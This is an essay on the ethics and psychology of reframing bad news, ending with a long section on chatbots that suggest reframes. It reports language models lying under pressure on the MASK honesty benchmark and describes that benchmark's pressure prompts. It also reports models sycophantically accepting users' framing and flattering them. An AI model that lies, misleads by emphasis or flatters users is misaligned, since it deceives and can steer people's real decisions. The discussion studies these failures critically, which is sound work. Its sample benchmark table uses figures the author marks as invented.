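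A related idea, called *depressive realism*, is that depressed people see themselves more accurately. Alloy and Abramson (1979) asked students how much control pressing or not pressing a button gave them over a green light. When they had no control but the light came on often, students who were not depressed thought they had some, and depressed students were closer to the truth. This suggested that illusions might protect people from depression. But when Moore and Fresco (2012) pooled the research, they found only a tiny difference in accuracy (*d* = −0.07). Dev and colleagues (2022), in "Sadder ≠ Wiser", repeated the button task with about 380 people and added a test of overconfidence. They found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms were more realistic on either test.

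Without depressive realism, there is less reason to think that people must choose between accuracy and well-being. Illusions could still help performance, and Tenney, Logg and Moore tested this in "(Too) Optimistic About Optimism" (2015). People in their experiments recommended optimism especially when someone's own efforts could affect the outcome. Optimism made people persist longer at a task, but it improved their results less than others had predicted. Similarly, a coach who tells a runner to believe in a personal best may be right that she will train harder, but he probably overestimates how much her optimism will improve her results.

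### What feeling better can cost

These studies concern beliefs that people already had. Research on reappraisal is closer to the case of choosing a frame. Ford and Troy argue that even when reappraisal succeeds, feeling better is not always good for the person.

People also can't count on reappraisal working. In two laboratory experiments, between a third and a half of participants felt worse when they tried to reappraise than when they reacted naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of those who tried it on the most stressful events of their day thought it had worked only slightly or not at all.

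The harms that arise when a frame does what the person wanted matter more here. Fear and anger prompt people to protect themselves. Ford and Troy describe experiments in which participants who calmed themselves accepted more unfair offers in one economic game and took greater risks in another. People who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship. Ford and Troy also speculate that someone who talks herself out of anger at racism may feel that she has betrayed her own experience.

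Much therefore depends on whether the person could do anything about the problem. Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013) measured how well people could use reappraisal to reduce their sadness in the laboratory, and asked about recent stress in their lives. People who were better at reappraisal had fewer symptoms of depression when the stress was beyond their control, but more when they could control it. Haines and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in daily life. These are correlations, so they do not prove that skilful reappraisal made anyone depressed, but they fit the idea that people who soothe themselves about a solvable problem may leave it unsolved.

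Politics is a clearer example of the same tradeoff. Ford and colleagues found that after the 2016 US presidential election, people who reappraised the result to feel better about it were less inclined to take political action. In later diary studies, reported in "The Political Is Personal" (2023), Ford and colleagues found that political news upset people and motivated them to act. On days when people calmed themselves by reappraisal or distraction, they reported greater well-being but less motivation to act. That may be a sensible tradeoff for someone who can't sleep, but the lost motivation is a drawback if she cares about the cause.

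The woman faces both sorts of stress, because she can't change the refusal but has some influence over the next round. Suppose asking for frank feedback would raise her chance of promotion next year from 0.3 to 0.5 if her work was the problem, and would make no difference if the budget was. With a credence of 0.2 in the budget explanation, she should expect feedback to add 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to her chance. With a credence of 0.9, she would expect it to add only 0.02, and might not bother to ask. Her mentor's reframe doesn't have this drawback, because remembering that the reviewer liked two projects still leaves her a reason to ask about the third.

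### Valuing the same thing in two ways

Her sister's reframe avoids most of these problems because the woman really does keep her evenings. A different objection to it is that a sensible person's preferences should not depend on how someone describes the options.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) gave the classic demonstration that framing affects choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When they described it as leaving 400 people to die for certain, only 22% did, although both options were the same as before. Most economists and philosophers regard being swayed by the wording as a plain mistake.

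José Luis Bermúdez agrees that many framing effects are mistakes, but argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that some are rational. His main example is Agamemnon, who in Greek myth must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez does not think Agamemnon is confused, because each description brings out reasons that the other leaves in the background, and a king who saw only one of them would understand his situation less well.

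The usual objection is that preferences like these can be circular. Suppose the woman has applied for next year's promotion. One evening she thinks of the free time she would lose, and would pay £10 to withdraw. The next morning she thinks of being passed over, and would pay £10 to apply again. She would then have spent £20 to end up where she started. A critic could add that Agamemnon has one strong reason for the sacrifice and one against it, rather than two complete preferences, and still has to decide which reason matters more.

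This criticism seems right about the moment of choice. Agamemnon can't both sail and stay, and the woman can't both apply and withdraw. But Bermúdez is persuasive that she should look at her life under both descriptions before then. Until she does, she may have no common scale for evenings and status, and looking at her life under only one description would not make her more rational. Her sister's reframe is reasonable as a way of getting her to consider the evenings again, but it becomes a problem if she can feel content only by never thinking about the post.

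She can test this by imagining that her manager rings tomorrow to offer her the promotion. If she would accept immediately, she does not value the evenings as much as she has been saying. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The woman has a better case than the fox, because she said she wanted free evenings before anyone refused her the promotion. But she also applied for a job that would have taken them away. Perhaps she has changed her mind since then, and how she spends her evenings would be some evidence of that. At first she used them to read job advertisements. If by June she has joined a choir and resents missing a rehearsal, her sister was probably right.

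## When is it honest to offer someone a frame one does not believe?

Other people offered the woman all four of her frames because they wanted to help, and they may not have believed them. Suppose the colleague who blamed the budget had heard nothing about the budget and privately suspected that the managers were unimpressed with her work. He meant well and she slept better, but whether he was honest depends on how he put it and what he could expect her to conclude.

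### Lying, misleading and not caring

Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) defines lying as saying something one believes to be false while taking oneself to be in a *warranting context*, a setting in which speakers guarantee that what they say is true. The definition excludes slips of the tongue, metaphor, exaggeration and irony. An actor on stage doesn't guarantee the truth of his lines, but a colleague talking over lunch does guarantee what he says. If the colleague says "The budget was cut" and thinks it wasn't, he lies, however kind his motive.

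People can also mislead each other with true statements. In one of Saul's examples, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. Her visitor saw him happy and healthy yesterday, but knows that a truck has since killed him. If the visitor says, "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy," every word is true, but the woman will wrongly conclude that her son is well. Saul doubts that misleading is generally better than lying, though many people feel that it is better here. She imagines a man who cooks with peanut oil for a guest with a deadly peanut allergy. When the guest asks about peanuts, the man truthfully answers that he didn't put any in, but his careful wording hardly excuses him.

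If the colleague has no idea whether there was a cut, he doesn't believe his statement is false, so on Saul's definition he isn't lying. He is closer to the bullshitter Harry Frankfurt describes in *On Bullshit* (2005). A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it is true, and hides that he isn't trying to get it right.

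### Asserting something and suggesting that someone try it

People in a conversation take some information for granted together, which philosophers call the *common ground*. In *Lying and Insincerity* (2018), Andreas Stokke holds that to assert something is to say it and thereby propose adding it to the common ground. On this view, a liar proposes adding something he believes to be false.

Her colleague could instead say, "Try thinking of it as a budget cut for a week." The woman could refuse, or ask what good it would do, but "That's not true" would make little sense as a reply. They might take the cut for granted while they work out how to word her email, but both know they are only supposing it, and she would have no grounds for repeating it to others as fact. So someone can suggest a frame he doesn't believe without lying.

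He can still mislead her, for instance by building a false claim into the suggestion. "Go easy on the managers now that they've lost their budget" is an instruction, but it makes sense only if they have lost it. Stokke thinks that questions with a false claim built into them can mislead but can't be lies. Ordinary speakers seem to be stricter. In "Can a Question Be a Lie?" (2021), Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues found that people tended to call such questions lies when the speaker believed the built-in claim was false and wanted to get it across, and that people judged instructions the same way.

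A suggestion can mislead even if it contains no claim. By offering this frame rather than another, the colleague gives the woman a reason to think he finds it plausible. If she complains later, he can say he only told her to try it. Camp warns that frames can provide cover for this kind of insinuation. Experiments suggest that listeners notice how speakers choose their words, which makes the warning more important.

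### What a choice of words gives away

Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if neither can be true without the other, such as "the glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty". Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a listener can still learn different things from such descriptions, because speakers don't choose between them at random. They call descriptions *information equivalent* only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from which one the speaker uses.

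In one experiment, researchers gave people a full glass of water and an empty one. They asked them to pour water from one to the other, then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. In a Dutch replication reported in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman, 2021), 84% of the people asked for the "empty" glass chose the one they had poured from, and 60% of those asked for the "full" glass chose the one they had poured into.

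Speakers tend to mention whatever there is more of than they expected. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. The die had either one black side and five white ones, or the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three blacks are more than you would expect from the first die and fewer than you would expect from the second.

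A listener who knows this can learn from the wording. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the die has one black side or five. If she hears "It came up black three out of six times", the probability of one black side is, by Bayes' rule, 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 0.70. If she hears "It came up white three out of six times", the probability is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 0.21. Both sentences describe the same rolls, but she would lose evidence about the die if she ignored the wording.

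The choice of words can also reveal a speaker's opinion. In another of these experiments, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same number of successful projects in both versions. They then described the team to a supervisor, and those who had read about the brilliant team were much more likely to give its success rate. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation. *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* describes a similar result by Teigen and Karevold. Speakers who knew a team was ahead of schedule preferred to say it had done 20% of the work, while those who knew it was behind preferred to say 80% was left. Listeners could infer from the wording whether the team was ahead or behind.

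These inferences can change what people think of someone. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, had 414 students read about a basketball player whose performance was "quite unusual". Those who read that he *made* 40% of his shots rated his value to a team at 4.93 out of 10, and those who read that he *missed* 60% rated it at 3.42. Other students, who were asked instead to estimate how a typical player performs, guessed on average that he makes 42% of his shots if they had read "made" and 49% if they had read "missed".

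The researchers then gave each of these guesses to a new student, along with a neutral description stating that the player made 40% and missed 60%. The new students rated him at 5.50 if their guess came from someone who had read "made", and at 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". The guesses alone had about half the effect of the wording (*d* = 0.40 against 0.81). In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball reacted less to the wording, presumably because they already knew what was typical.

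Many people also think it sensible to be influenced by how a speaker frames something. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) asked participants whether a patient should be influenced by her doctor saying "80% cured" rather than "20% remain sick". Just over half thought this would be in her interest, and reading arguments for or against it made no significant difference. McKenzie and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown that inferences from a speaker's wording explain choices between a certain and a risky option, like those in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

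The same reasoning applies to reframes, although none of these experimenters offered anyone a reframe, and a reframe is usually more than a rewording of what the listener already thought. Suppose the colleague would suggest the budget frame with a probability of 0.6 if there had been a cut, since he would probably have heard talk of it, and with a probability of 0.2 if there had not. The woman starts with a credence of 0.2 that there was a cut. After his suggestion, it should be (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.43. He has more than doubled it without asserting anything. If he adds that he has heard nothing either way and chose the frame only because it might help her sleep, she has no reason to raise her credence above 0.2.

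### What each of the four speakers vouches for

When the colleague says "The budget was cut. It was not about you," he makes two claims and implies that he has some basis for them. He deceives her if he believes either claim is false, and he presents a guess as information if he doesn't know whether they are true. If the budget was cut but he knows the managers would have refused her anyway, saying only "The budget was cut" also deceives her, and leaves her as misinformed as a lie would.

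The mentor's remark most resembles the experiments. The reviewer praised two projects and criticised one, so the mentor could have mentioned either number, just as the participants could mention either the research team's successes or its failures. By choosing the praise, she suggests that she thinks the review was good overall. If she knows that the third project decided the outcome, she misleads the woman with a true statement, much as Saul's visitor does.

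The woman's sister asserts that the woman once said she wanted free evenings, and implies that they still matter to her. The sister doesn't have to care about free evenings herself, because the question is what the woman wants. The remark would be dishonest if the sister were sure that the woman would trade every evening for the post, or if she mainly wanted the woman free to babysit.

The friend claims nothing about the promotion, but by suggesting the exercise she implies that she expects it to help. Calling this a middle chapter also hints that better ones will follow, so she can't honestly suggest it if she has heard that the company is about to close the woman's department.

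*On glasses half full or half empty* treats what a frame conveys about its background as a *default implicature*, something listeners take a speaker to imply unless the context suggests otherwise. A speaker can therefore prevent a false inference by saying something that rules it out.

| Speaker | What the woman might wrongly infer | What the speaker could add |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | He has heard something about the budget | "I don't know why they refused you. Assuming it was money might just make Monday easier." |
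| Mentor | The review was good overall | "The third project may have decided it, so ask them about that." |
| Sister | She is better off without the post | "You may still want the job more. I just didn't want you to forget the evenings." |
| Friend | Things will work out | "I've no idea how it ends." |

Trials in which patients knew their pills were inert suggest that such candour need not destroy the benefit. The disclosure must also be true. If the colleague knows that the managers find her work weak, he can't honestly say "I don't know why they refused you". He could say he would rather not discuss the reason, but she would probably guess that it was unflattering. It may be kinder to tell her what he knows, or to offer no explanation and help her with the email.

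### Treating a feeling without correcting the belief behind it

Healers have long offered frames they don't believe. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, wrote a treatise on curing the passions. It is lost, but the Christian writer Origen describes some of its advice in *Against Celsus*. Stoics held that virtue is the only good and that passions such as anger and grief involve false judgments about what is good. Chrysippus still thought that a healer should work with whatever the patient already believed, rather than begin by correcting those judgments. If the patient thinks pleasure is the goal of life, the healer should argue from that, and he should do the same if the patient thinks there are three kinds of good. A person overcome by a passion is in no state to discuss ethical theory, and the chance to help him may pass while he and the healer argue.

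Origen admires this concern for other people in Chrysippus, while noting that he used arguments he did not approve of. But Chrysippus didn't need to say anything false. "If pleasure is what matters, your anger is depriving you of a great deal of it" can be true even if pleasure isn't what matters. The patient might infer that his healer shares his view of pleasure, but probably not if the healer is a well-known Stoic.

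In *Change* (1974), Paul Watzlawick, John Weakland and Richard Fisch, therapists at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, describe reframing as changing a situation's meaning by putting it in a new frame that fits the facts at least as well as the old one. They chose a frame by how well it suited the client's outlook and whether it got him unstuck. They saw no point in asking which frame was true, because they doubted that a situation has a single correct meaning.

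One of their clients was a man with a bad stammer who had to work as a salesman. The therapists pointed out that customers are put off by fast, smooth sales talk but listen patiently to someone who struggles to speak. They told him to keep stammering even if he began to feel more at ease. Their claim about customers is plausible enough. The instruction presumably had another purpose too, since a man who is trying to stammer no longer has to worry about stopping himself.

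### The charge of manipulation

When therapists plan instructions like this one to bring about a particular change, it is usually called *strategic therapy*. Critics have long objected that it is manipulative. The therapist picks a story for its effect and may keep his reasons to himself, so the client can't judge whether the story is sound or whether she wants that kind of treatment. This seems rather like the indifference to truth that Frankfurt describes, although the therapist is trying to help.

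Watzlawick and his co-authors replied that no therapist can avoid influencing clients, not even a psychoanalyst who sits silently behind the couch. They argued that therapists should therefore ask how to use their influence in the client's interest rather than how to avoid it. In a research review, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) likewise call framing a natural and unavoidable feature of human communication.

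This is a good answer to anyone who thinks therapists should have no influence, but it doesn't justify hiding how they influence people. The mentor can't describe the review without stressing something, but she can easily mention the third project too. A therapist who picks frames for their effect can say so. He would then no longer be hiding, as Frankfurt's bullshitter does, that he isn't choosing his words for their truth.

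The reply is weakest when the therapist's plan involves someone who never asked for help. *Change* recommends "benevolent sabotage" to parents who have lost control of a teenage son. The parents stop making threats and admit that they can't force him to come home on time. But they lock the door, and when he comes home late they leave him waiting outside, then apologise sleepily for taking so long. The son hasn't agreed to any of this, even if his parents have.

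Evidence that these methods work does not settle whether concealment is justified. Shoham-Salomon and Rosenthal (1987) pooled 12 sets of results on *paradoxical interventions*, in which a therapist typically tells clients to keep up the symptom they complain of. On average, these were about as effective as other treatments, and they were more effective when the therapist also gave the symptom a positive meaning. This is some evidence in favour of reframing, but it doesn't show that clients would have improved less if their therapists had explained what they were doing.

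### When the therapist believes the story too

David Jopling raises a worry in *Talking Cures and Placebo Effects* (2008) that also applies to sincere therapists. Suppose the woman sees a therapist who helps people understand themselves, and she comes to think that she fears her managers because she once feared her father. She feels better, and both take this as a sign that the insight is true. Jopling argues that her relief might be a kind of placebo effect, because a false insight would also have given her an explanation, some hope and the attention of an expert, and might have helped just as much.

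Jerome Frank, in *Persuasion and Healing*, describes a small study in which Mendel prepared six interpretations vague enough to suit almost anyone and offered them to four patients during therapy. In 20 of the 24 cases, the patient became less anxious. With four patients and no comparison group, the study shows only that an interpretation doesn't always have to fit the person to calm her.

Frank and Jopling draw different lessons from facts like these. Frank thinks every successful therapy offers what he calls a myth, an account of the patient's troubles that she finds plausible, and that this account helps by restoring her morale, whether or not it is correct. This troubles Jopling because many clients go to therapy to find out the truth about themselves. A client who has paid for two years of self-discovery could reasonably feel cheated if she has received a comforting but false account,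 even if it helped her and her therapist believed it.

### What a person agrees to when she asks for help

Defenders of useful fictions can argue that the client has already agreed to them. People accept treatment without approving every step of it, and someone who asks a therapist for help expects images, exercises and stories. Pointing out each fiction could also spoil its effect. The American Medical Association's ethical guidance allows a doctor to use a placebo if the patient has agreed beforehand that one may be among her treatments, and he doesn't have to tell her which treatment it is. The woman could similarly tell her therapist in January to use whatever stories he thinks will help.

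Critics can accept this for the novel and still reject it for the budget. If the therapist tells her that there was a cut, she may turn down a job elsewhere because of it, as well as using it to get to sleep. She came to him for help with her sleep, not her career. She also can't protect herself, because she doesn't know which of his statements to check. Blease, Lilienfeld and Kelley (2016) argue for more openness about therapy in general, on the grounds that informed consent should include what researchers know about why it works.

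The critics have the better argument about claims of fact, and Saul's definition helps to explain why. Suppose the woman says, "Tell me anything that helps, true or not." Her therapist then no longer guarantees that his reassurances are true, so he doesn't lie if he tells her that the budget was cut. But without that guarantee, she has little reason to believe him. Her permission covers the story if just imagining it can help her. But if she would have to believe it to benefit, giving permission makes the story less likely to help, unless she forgets that she gave it.

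Under a general permission, the woman also has to discount her therapist's true statements of fact, because she knows that some of his statements are inventions. When he tells her, correctly, that a panic attack won't stop her heart, she will have to wonder whether he made that up. An agreement about placebo pills largely avoids this problem, because an inert pill doesn't make a patient's other pills any weaker.

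## What should a language model do when it suggests a reframe it does not hold true?

The woman might also ask a chatbot about the refusal. A language model can offer her all four frames in a few seconds, but its only information about her case is her own account and, if she pastes it in, the review. Whether it can honestly suggest the budget explanation depends partly on what it holds true, which is harder to establish for a model than for her colleague.

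### Finding out what a model holds true

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to plain questions with their answers when they have a reason to lie. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives without pressure to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently. They acknowledge that people still disagree about whether models believe anything in the human sense.

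The benchmark has about 1,500 examples. Each concerns one checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about it neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They also give the model a prompt that makes a false answer attractive, for instance because a press statement would look better with a different figure. A second language model works out what each reply implies about the proposition. If the model's reply to that prompt contradicts its belief, it counts as a lie. A noncommittal reply counts as evasion. A model whose neutral answers disagree is classed as having "no belief", so its reply can't count as a lie.

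Accuracy is a separate score. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts push the model to deny a well-known fact or to hide information given privately in its instructions. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation.

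Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lying rates for ten. Of those ten, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, so even Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or had no belief in at least 27%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can know the right answer and still say something else.

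Two checks offer some support for the method. When researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had replied under pressure, whether its reply was true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

For reframes, though, the benchmark has large gaps. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out lies of omission, matters of opinion and obvious role-play, so it doesn't cover most of what the mentor, the sister and the friend say. The budget explanation is a factual claim, but the benchmark misses it for another reason. If a model has no information about the company and is asked neutrally why someone was refused a promotion there, it will probably give different answers each time or say it can't tell. It then has no belief about the budget, so telling the woman "It was the budget" would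 not count as a lie. It would be closer to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, and a model that comforts strangers is far more likely to do that than to contradict a belief it holds.

### A test for reframes

A version for reframes would have to measure degree of belief instead of a yes or no, and consider what a reply leads people to think as well as what it states.

1. Researchers write a situation like the woman's, with a fixed set of facts about the review, the email and the lift.
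2. In a neutral conversation, they ask the model several times, in different words, how likely it is that money was the reason. The average is its own estimate.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model gets the same facts from someone who is upset and wants to feel better.
4. People who have read the facts estimate the same probability before and after they read the model's reply, and say how comforting they found it.

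A reply is misleading to the extent that it moves readers' beliefs away from the model's own estimate. The figures below are invented to show how the results might look.

| Reply | Claim that readers assess | Model's own estimate | Readers before | Readers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was almost certainly the budget." | Money was the reason | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "I can't tell why they refused you. Try writing the email as if it was money." | Money was the reason | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
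| "Your reviewer praised two of your three projects." | The review was favourable overall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "Read this as the middle chapter of a novel." | She will get the post next year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All four replies would probably pass the original benchmark. On this one, the first would fail badly and the third would partly fail, even though it is true.

The upset person must not supply any new evidence, or the model could have a good reason to change its estimate. Ren and colleagues took the same precaution and avoided placeholder names like "ABC Company", which can make a prompt look like a test. A harder problem is that no question is perfectly neutral. If rewording the question moves the model's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the model has no stable view to compare with the reply. Researchers should then report the model as uncertain and count any confident explanation as a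 failure.

### The rules that developers have published

In *Claude's Constitution*, its current rules for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be more honest than many people think they need to be. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a present it dislikes. Anthropic also tells it not to create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading hints. Saul's visitor, who says truthfully that the dead son was well yesterday, would break this rule.

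The rules apply only to *sincere assertions*, in which the speaker claims in the first person that something is true. *Performative assertions* are exempt because both sides know they are not the speaker's own view. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, a role-play or even a lie, Claude can provide it without being dishonest. Anthropic takes a similar view of answers given within a practice whose framework is clear from context. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without adding that tarot doesn't predict anything, because the user can ask separately whether it does. A model may therefore suggest the novel frame freely, and may reason from a budget cut if the woman has asked it to suppose one.

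In Anthropic's most relevant example, someone's pet has died of a preventable illness that was not caught in time, and the owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic says Claude need not claim that nothing could have been done. Claude could point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner did not have at the time, and that their grief shows how much they cared. The aim is to avoid deception while choosing what to emphasise and how to say it kindly.

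This conflicts slightly with the ban on selective emphasis. The owner asked a direct question, and the honest answer is probably yes. If Claude offers only the two comforting remarks, the owner may conclude that the answer is no. The remark about hindsight is also a factual claim. It is true if the symptoms were easy to miss, but false if a vet had told the owner to bring the animal back the next day and the owner forgot. A reply such as "Seeing a vet earlier might have helped, but from what you describe, the signs were easy to miss" answers the question and keeps most of the comfort. If the owner seems unsure, it would be better still for Claude to find out gently how much they want to know before answering, which Anthropic allows.

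Emphasis is acceptable as long as the person ends up with a roughly accurate picture. This standard is sensible, but the model has to predict what the person will infer, and nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether it predicted well.

One version of OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), ruled out even white lies meant to make someone feel better. In its example, a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model should say that it can't predict this and offer to talk about how people rebuild trust, rather than say it is sure she will forgive him. OpenAI also objected to telling a frustrated artist "I bet you're better than you think at drawing faces" when the model had never seen the drawings. A better reply would acknowledge that faces are hard and suggest ways to practise.

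OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a looser rule, under which the model should be polite but avoid white lies that could amount to flattery and harm the user's interests. Read literally, this might permit a harmless white lie. The budget explanation would hardly be harmless, since the woman may rely on it when she decides about another job.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around a set of underlying values, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists honesty, transparency, care and respect for people's autonomy among those values. It also reports that, under the Spec, users can explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one just because it thinks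 they would like to hear it. So the woman can say "Give me the most generous reading of my managers" and get one. If she writes only "It was the budget, wasn't it?", she hasn't asked the model to agree.

### Do the rules help with hard cases?

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, finds the new Spec similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice, which suggests that OpenAI has not moved far on white lies. He thinks the document is solid overall. His main new complaint is that in many of the added examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so a model or a reader can't learn from these examples what to do when the considerations conflict.

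The older example of the unfaithful boyfriend has the same weakness, because the honest reply is also the kind one. Nobody could be sure that his girlfriend will forgive him, and claiming to be sure might lead him to handle things badly. The mentor's remark about the two praised projects would be a better example, because it is true, kind and possibly misleading. Anthropic's example of the bereaved pet owner is closer to what is needed, though Anthropic describes the aim of the reply more fully than its limits.

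Developers also can't guarantee that models follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports a test by OpenAI with 596 short prompts covering the March 2026 version of its Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, including its own. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are few for such a broad document and do not reflect how often each situation comes up in real use. The prompts were also simple everyday requests, which put a model under much less pressure than a distressed person who writes forty messages and plainly hopes for one particular answer.

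### How people respond to reframes written by models

Early studies mainly tested whether models could write good reframes. Ashish Sharma and colleagues (2023) collected 600 examples from mental health practitioners, each with a situation, a negative thought and a reframe, and used them to guide a model. In a study with over 2,000 visitors to a mental health website, people preferred highly empathic or specific reframes to overly positive ones. Hongli Zhan and colleagues (2024) gave models written principles for reappraisal, and psychologists judged that even fairly small models could then offer useful reappraisals to people who had posted about their troubles online.

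Sharma and colleagues (2024) later tested a tool that guides people through reframing their own thoughts, with more than 15,000 users. Two thirds said their negative emotion became less intense. That is encouraging, but some of them would presumably have felt better after ten minutes of writing without a model.

A reframe can be specific without being true. "One failed hackathon doesn't make you a failure as a programmer" is specific and true, but "You lost because the judges were tired" may be invented. Some later researchers use a criterion closer to truth. *Crisp* (2025), a project on supportive dialogues that help people restructure negative thoughts, counts a reframe as rational if strong evidence guides it and as irrational if it rests on unrealistic assumptions. However, an evaluator who sees only the conversation can check whether the reframe follows from what the user said, but not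 whether the judges were tired.

Other work has focused on the models' skill. *Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating, and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) compared ways of getting models to reason before they reframe. Adding a reasoning strategy to an ordinary model worked better than using a model specially trained to reason. Better reasoning might make reframes more accurate by helping the model identify comforting explanations that have no support, but it could equally help the model find more convincing explanations that are also unsupported.

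*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) comes closest to the mentor's reframe. It starts from the observation that harsh comments discourage people and can stop them from improving their work. The researchers had a model write a positive summary to go with critical feedback on a piece of writing. This is a fairly safe form of emphasis because the writer still gets the criticism. If she saw only the summary, she might think the piece was nearly finished.

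None of these measures shows how a reframe changes what someone believes. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) used a better design to study belief in conspiracy theories. About 2,200 people who believed a conspiracy theory rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued against it, and rated it again. Their confidence fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and judged almost all of them true.

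Researchers could do the same with reframes by asking users, before and after a conversation, how likely the painful thought and the new explanation are, and by checking the model's factual claims where possible. If a user's credence in the budget explanation rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and the model had no information about the budget, the conversation would have misled her even if she felt better. If her mood improved but her credence stayed at 0.2, the reframe would have helped without her believing it.

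### When the user brings the frame

The woman will often arrive with a frame of her own. She might write, "My managers have it in for me. How do I get through Monday?" A model that goes straight to breathing exercises and email templates has accepted her account of the managers without saying so. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although she may not want to hear that her managers are against her.

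In "ELEPHANT" (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how far models protect users' self-image. In replies to requests for personal advice, models accepted the user's framing about nine times in ten, while people did so about six times in ten. When the researchers presented the same moral conflict from each side, in about half of the cases models told both parties that they were in the right. At least one of those answers must usually have been wrong, whatever the model believed.

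The human figure is a reminder that accepting a frame is often reasonable. Someone who asks how to get through Monday may not want a discussion of her managers' motives. Accepting the frame becomes a problem when the advice depends on it. For example, "Keep a record of every conversation in case you need a lawyer" makes sense only if the managers are hostile.

In "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested how such agreement affects people. They ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, and in one of them people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People were more convinced that they were right, and less willing to repair the relationship, when the model took their side. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

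That last result creates a bad incentive, because developers train models partly on which replies users like, and users like being told they are right. The incentive applies across all of a model's users, whereas a colleague who invents a budget cut has no reason to do so for everyone he meets. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o, and later said it had given too much weight to signals such as users' thumbs-up ratings.

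### Four replies to the woman

Suppose the woman tells a model about the refusal, the review, the curt email and the silence in the lift, and asks for help seeing them differently. The model could offer her any of the four frames honestly, but it would need to word each one differently.

| Frame | Does it need a disclosure? | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| The budget | Yes, always | "I can't tell from this why they refused you. You could write Monday's email as though money was the reason, which should keep it friendly. I wouldn't use that assumption to decide about another job." |
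| The two praised projects | Yes, if she may rely on the review as a whole | "Your reviewer liked two of the three projects, which is easy to forget today. The third may have mattered more, so ask them about it." |
| The free evenings | Only about where the model got the idea | "A few weeks ago you told me you wanted your evenings free, and you still have them. Has that changed?" |
| The novel | No | "Try describing this week as the middle chapter of a novel. What does the heroine notice that she missed before?" |

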